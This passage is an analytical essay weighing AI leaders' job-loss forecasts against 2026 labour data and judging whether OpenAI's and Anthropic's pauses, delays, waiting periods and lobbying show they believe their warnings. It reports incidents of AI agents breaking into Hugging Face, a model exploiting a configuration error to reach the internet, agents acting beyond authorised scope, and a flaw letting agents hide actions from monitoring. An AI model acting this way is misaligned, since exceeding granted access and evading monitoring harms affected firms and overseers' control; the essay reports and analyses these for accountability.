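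The top of his unemployment range is also hard to reconcile with his forecast of job losses. If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappear, and everyone who held one keeps looking and finds nothing, unemployment rises by half of those jobs' share of the labour force. For unemployment to rise by six points, these jobs would have to make up 12% of the labour force, which is believable. For it to rise by 16 points, they would have to make up 32%, or about 54 million people, which seems far too many to count as entry-level office staff. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to take work from experienced people, or from people outside offices.

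### The labour market in late 2026

American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment was 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobs Rose in October as Real Average Hourly Earnings Held Steady* (2026). A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2026) put the rate at 4.2% and job growth at only 29,000. Unemployment has fallen by half a point since November 2025. METR thinks Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled over much the same period. Garicano notes that the unemployment rate is half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999.

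The December figures look similar. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, according to Carew's *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report*. The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that job openings had reached their highest level in more than two years and that layoffs had fallen.

The 4.1% for October is far below both straight-line paths in the table and more than a point below the doubling path to 20%. It is only 0.4 points below the doubling path to 10%, and ordinary swings in the economy could hide a difference that small. Only five of the 48 months in Amodei's window had passed by October, so his forecast can still come true, but its early and severe versions have failed.

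Amodei could reply that most firms have barely started using AI. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that 25.0% of US establishments use it, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share in a Census Bureau survey had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Neither figure measures how heavily a firm uses AI, so an office that drafts one letter a month with a chatbot counts the same as one that has replaced its call centre.

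The weakness is concentrated in the work AI does best. According to a calculation from ADP payroll data republished by Freedom Bunker, private employment grew by 769,000 between December 2025 and November 2026, and health, education and construction accounted for 85% of the growth. Professional and business services lost 108,000 jobs, about 0.5% of the sector's 22 million or so. At that pace, the sector would take roughly a century to lose half its jobs, but employment among its youngest staff could have fallen much faster than the total.

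Goldman's economists also see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Across industries, they find a statistically significant link between higher AI use and both slower job growth and higher unemployment. This link alone doesn't rule out other causes, such as high interest rates and technology firms cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

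Employers attributed nearly 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. That is a small number next to the roughly 10 million more people who would be out of work at even 10% unemployment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 for all reasons, 59% above the average November since 2015. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may not disclose AI's role.

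Layoffs may also be the wrong measure of AI's effect on jobs. Axios described a sequence in which companies first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace staff with software. The first two steps put few people out of work, but they would lead to a market with little hiring or firing. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, describes today's market this way, with the lowest turnover she has seen outside the pandemic. The rise in job openings counts against this reading, since companies at the first step should be advertising fewer jobs.

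### Young workers

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use ADP payroll records to compare workers of the same age in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do more or fewer of the tasks. The title of their August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", but they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs.

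The 19% gap is relative, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost. If employment fell by 11% in exposed jobs and rose by 10% in the others, the gap would still be 19%, because 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81. The gap has grown, though, from 13% in the first edition in August 2025. If it grew by another six points a year, it would reach about 41% by May 2030. That is less than half even for the most exposed jobs, and Amodei's forecast covers all entry-level office work. This projection is only a rough guide, because the two editions may not be strictly comparable.

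A gap of this size would barely move national unemployment. Suppose that 2.5 million people aged 22 to 25 would otherwise have worked in the most exposed jobs. If 19% were out of work instead, that would be 475,000 people, or less than 0.3% of the labour force. Steady national unemployment is therefore compatible with a bad few years for graduates.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as an alternative explanation. Its effects are hard to separate from those of AI, because most of the work that AI can do on a screen can also be done from home. Managers who seldom see their staff may also prefer people who need no training. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in their first edition that jobs suited to remote work were not driving the result, which supports AI as the cause but doesn't prove it. Remote work spread in 2020 and has since levelled off, so a gap that keeps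 widening as AI improves would fit the AI explanation better.

Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, drew together 18 months of the company's research in July 2026 and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude is used to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment hadn't risen in the first group relative to the second. He also found no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handled every task. But he accepted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

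McCrory works for a company with an interest in the answer, but his finding is more credible because it contradicts the company's chief executive. His comparison, however, leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Entry-level losses would appear first among these graduates, so his result and the Stanford one can both be right.

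McCrory doesn't expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by July 2027. His forecast and Amodei's could both be right if unemployment follows the doubling path to 10%, which puts it at 4.8% in May 2027, but they are hard to reconcile on any of the other three paths.

### Figures that would settle it

The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but anyone who picks them now can't adjust them later to suit the result.

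| Forecast | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: unemployment of 10–20% by May 2030 | 5.5% or more by May 2028, without a recession, and rising fastest among office workers | Still below 5% at the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone by May 2030 | A gap above 30% for young workers by mid-2028, with their numbers falling outright | A gap that stays near 20%, or closes while AI use spreads |
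| Anthropic researcher, 2025: white-collar work automated, very likely by June 2027 | Whole office departments closing in many large firms | Office employment in mid-2027 close to today's |
| McCrory, 2026: no noticeable rise due to AI by July 2027 | Exposed workers doing no worse than others | Unemployment among exposed workers up by a point more than among others |

If unemployment is still below 5% at the end of 2028, it would have to rise by more than three and a half points a year to reach 10% by May 2030. That is faster than it rose in 2007–09, and few people would expect it. A recession would make the national rate a poor test of the forecast, because unemployment would rise whatever effect AI had. The comparison between exposed and unexposed workers would then be more useful.

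Altman's 2025 forecast isn't in the table because he didn't say when it would come true. The nearest official measure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections by occupation. McCrory notes that the Bureau expects jobs such as customer support, data entry and technical writing to grow more slowly through 2034.

### Altman's revision

On 26 May 2026 Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong", Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some companies in the field talk about.

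His reversal is a good test of the two explanations for the leaders' claims, because it concerns one question and outsiders can compare his new view with the data and with what he told other audiences.

The data support what Altman said about the past, so he had evidence for his revision. Unemployment was low, and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published on 25 April, a month before the speech. The paper sorted 921 occupations covering 148 million US jobs into four groups, from those at risk of automation to those likely to change little. It argued that AI might be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want a person, somebody has to be accountable, or lower prices raise demand. It also said that early evidence showed no simple pattern of displacement.

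He didn't cite them, and Claims Journal says he gave no job figures. He explained instead that he had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, found that people care about dealing with people, and gone back to writing some himself. This is weak evidence about entry-level work, because colleagues may want to hear from the head of OpenAI himself, but hardly anybody minds who checks an invoice. The same week, City AM's *‘Delighted to be wrong’* noted that Standard Chartered, a British bank, had just announced almost 8,000 back-office job cuts as it spent more on AI.

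Altman had a motive to sound reassuring, because OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a share offering within weeks. Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* argues that the coming offerings dictated the industry's softer line, since it made sense to promote AI as a way to raise productivity. A public backlash and slower job losses than feared may also have contributed, according to the article.

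Amodei's record weakens the argument that share offerings explain executives' reassurances, though an offering may have made reassurance more attractive. Anthropic was preparing its own offering, so he had the same motive as Altman at the same time. He softened his warnings in early May but hardened them again in June, when his lawyers had most reason to want him quiet. Christopher Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, said in the week of Altman's speech that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale".

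Altman repeated his new line at Stanford's business school in October, saying he didn't expect a job apocalypse "in the way that many people talk about", according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students*. He expected substantial short-term disruption but thought the change might be slower than some forecast. Infobae's *Si vas a entrar al mundo laboral, conviene empezar tu carrera* (2026) reports that he also told the students that AI would take over large parts of today's jobs entirely. He told bankers and students much the same thing five months apart, which fits a real change of mind better than tailoring his message to each audience. He could also be repeating a company line everywhere.

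The job figures support Altman's remark that "less has happened than I expected", but his forecast that "there won't be an apocalypse" goes beyond that evidence. He hedged the forecast himself, saying of the risk that "it still may", as City AM quotes him. He gave a reason to take that hedge seriously on 2 November, when he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had generally been unable to do many white-collar tasks at the start of 2026 but could now do many parts of those jobs, according to Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026). If he is right, the reassuring job figures he welcomed in May mostly reflect the effects of weaker AI than employers can now buy. That makes them a poor basis for predicting office jobs in 2027, and he has given no other basis for his forecast.

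## Whether the companies act on the warnings

In November Amodei and Altman both asked for limits on their own industry. Asking is easy and can bring good publicity, so it is weak evidence of what they believe. Delaying a product is stronger evidence, because it costs money and a leader who didn't believe his own warnings would be less willing to do it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of leaders who feared AI would publish a warning, and so would 60% of leaders who didn't fear it but liked the attention. A warning would then be 1.5 times as likely from a leader who feared AI, so an observer who started at even odds should become 60% confident that the leader was afraid. If 40% of the fearful leaders would delay a model by some months but only 5% of the others would, a delay would be 8 times as likely from a fearful leader, and an observer starting from even odds should become 89%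 confident.

It is harder to infer anything from a company's decision to keep building, because even leaders who fear AI may build it if they expect rivals to go on without them. Anthropic has long argued that safety work requires building the most advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. On that view, a careful company would not make anyone safer by dropping out.

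The argument is convenient because companies can use it to justify almost any amount of building. But outsiders can check two of its implications. A company that keeps going only because of its rivals should want rules that also bind those rivals, and it should be most willing to slow down when it is ahead.

### Pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said at the time its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own.

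OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

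Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The two pauses add up to 25 days. The shelved release probably cost more, since customers could buy a rival's newest model in the meantime. But a company might have commercial reasons to hold back an agent that exceeds its instructions, because few firms would want to buy one.

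All of these steps followed an incident or a failed test. A company with no particular view about superintelligence would also shut things down after its software broke into another firm, if only for fear of lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's leaders worry about controlling their current models, but weaker evidence of what they expect next. Altman told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

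He also said that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that it is safe. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company meets that standard. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

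### Anthropic's delays and its waiting period

Anthropic has held a model back for longer. Amodei wrote on X in October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The racing argument implies that a worried company will hold back when it is ahead.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

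In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk teams have, though not to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that each company chooses its own reviewers. Mowshowitz thinks that, in practice, neither company has fully delivered the promised employee-like access. Even so, METR's November finding about Anthropic's speed embarrassed the company while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

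On 30 November Amodei announced further steps, which Parekh says he called experiments and not permanent commitments:

- Anthropic will start pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improve.
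- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, which makes the delay better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company believes its own warnings. The delay's cost is uncertain. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If all that growth came from new models, and a six-week delay set back all later growth by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. This is close to a worst case, because sales also grow for other reasons.

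The delay might also raise revenue for a while, because chips that aren't pretraining a new model can serve customers. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The delay would hurt the company later if a rival's model were better in the spring.

The pause in releases could cost Anthropic more if it lasts, because more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products on sale when the pause began.

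Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its S-1, where a false statement carries legal risk. Nothing comparable supports the 14-day wait. Anthropic alone decides which research counts as improving capabilities and which counts as safety work, which is exempt.

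### Whether 14 days is negligible

Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen, but his own company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days. Häggström finds this offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's ability to stop it, in which case the six waits would give humanity 84 more days.

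Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that research stops during the wait. Suppose a new model lets researchers work v times as fast as the previous one did. During a wait of d days they carry on with the previous model and finish what would have taken them d/v days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them

d × (1 − 1/v) days.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
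|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost | 12.6 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost | 54 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost | 81 days lost |

The gain today is probably closest to 1.2 or lower, since METR's estimates imply that all of Anthropic's use of AI has sped it up by less than a factor of two. In that case, six waits of 14 days would delay the sixth model by only 14 days. In the runaway that Amodei fears, each model would be far better than the last, and each wait would add nearly its full length to the delay. A 90-day rule would then slow development substantially, but 14 days would still be too short for people to test and understand a much more capable system.

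Häggström is therefore right that the wait is negligible as a safety measure. Amodei calls it a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to investor pressure to keep pace. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei defends the six-week delay as "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that Anthropic is giving something up, but not to Häggström, who cares how much safer the delay makes everyone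 else. Six weeks of preparation helps only if Anthropic uses the time to solve something. The company reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although index funds were also buying. Gizmodo had argued in September that such calls for a slowdown let companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to seem more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. If caution attracts customers and recruits, a company gives up less by being cautious than it appears to, so its caution is weaker evidence that it believes its own warnings.

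### The dropped pledge and the money

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to hold back dangerous models until they had adequate safeguards and to define the safety standard for each level of risk before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its October 2024 revision of the policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

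The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Futurism).

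Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway, with no guarantee from its rivals. It was no longer obliged to stop, but it could still choose to. That choice gives outsiders less assurance than a promise would, because the company can stop when it hurts least and doesn't have to stop when it hurts more.

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, although Mowshowitz notes that it already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A company that wanted to be free to slow down might have avoided the stock market. The founders do have some protection. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors who dislike a pause can't outvote them. Those investors can still sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that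 Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might fall behind.

Anthropic needs money for computing. In its draft prospectus, it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or due regardless of use (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Other totals run up to about $800 billion because they include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. Yeni Şafak puts the firm commitments at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026.

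These contracts commit more money than any other action in the record, and they support one half of the warnings, that AI will keep improving. A company that expected AI to level off soon would be reckless to sign them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two thirds of its computing budget on research, training and internal use, which suggests it is not only betting that people will buy more of the AI that already exists.

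The same contracts make it harder to act on the other half. The firm commitments average about $41 billion a year, or $800 million a week, so a six-week halt to all work would leave nearly $5 billion of contracted computing unused. Delaying one training run would avoid most of that cost because other work can use the chips, so Anthropic's later pauses are likely to be partial too.

OpenAI's spending is harder to interpret. Its $500 billion Stargate plan for AI infrastructure is about the size of Anthropic's commitments, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, so only part of the money at risk is its own. It has also put off its share sale until 2027. Yeni Şafak attributes the delay to a wish to see how the market receives Anthropic, not to concern about safety.

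### What they asked lawmakers for

If a company keeps developing AI only because it fears its rivals, it should want laws that bind them. California considered such a law in 2024, Senate Bill 1047. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed the bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less convincing because Altman argued against compulsory approval in his 2025 Senate testimony.

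According to Big Technology, Amodei wrote in The New York Times in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. Anthropic also endorsed a later Californian law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its state lobbying was unrelated to safety, including at least $90,000 spent in California to promote data-centre construction.

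On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law" (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

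The word "imminent" is poorly suited to the risk Amodei warned of in September, a destructive swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. A judge who had to find an imminent risk might refuse to block a model until much of that time had passed, and by then the developer could already have used it to build the next model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members had introduced that summer. He allowed that the explanation might be innocent, since a company might distrust the president who would hold the power. Anthropic had reason to distrust Trump, whose administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reached a harsher conclusion,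 that the company feared rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce them against everyone.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, that some ideas about pacing were too new to put into law, and that Anthropic would narrow the parts overriding state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill. Six weeks later Amodei publicly asked for far more: a compulsory wait, power to block training as well as release, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. He named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. Until Anthropic lobbies for a bill with these measures, the October draft is better evidence of what it will accept.

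Critics also say that such rules protect the leading companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and these thresholds would exempt start-ups.

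They don't spare a serious challenger the cost of compliance. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget but well under 1% of Anthropic's. So the objection holds for testing and audits, but not for the waiting period.

### What each company seems to believe

Anthropic's leaders almost certainly expect rapid change, since they have staked the company on it by signing contracts they can't cancel. Their conduct also fits a real fear of the technology. They held Mythos back while they were ahead, delayed a model when no incident had forced them to, and let in evaluators they can't silence. But none of these steps threatened the company's place among the leaders, and the private bill proposed much less than the public essay. People would behave this way if they believed the warnings and also believed that losing the race would make things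 worse. Anthropic would give much stronger evidence of fear if it extended the delay past January while a rival released something better, or if it adopted a 60-day wait of its own.

OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence on both points. Its spending plans fit a belief in rapid change, but they also fit ordinary commercial ambition, partly because others share the cost. Its pauses followed failures it could hardly ignore, and the one in September lasted 11 days. Before July 2026, little in the company's record on legislation suggested that its leaders feared losing control of AI. Since then it has stopped work twice, held back a model and published competitively sensitive data on its progress, which fits Altman's change of emphasis in September. It has yet to back a specific law that would bind it as tightly as its rivals.
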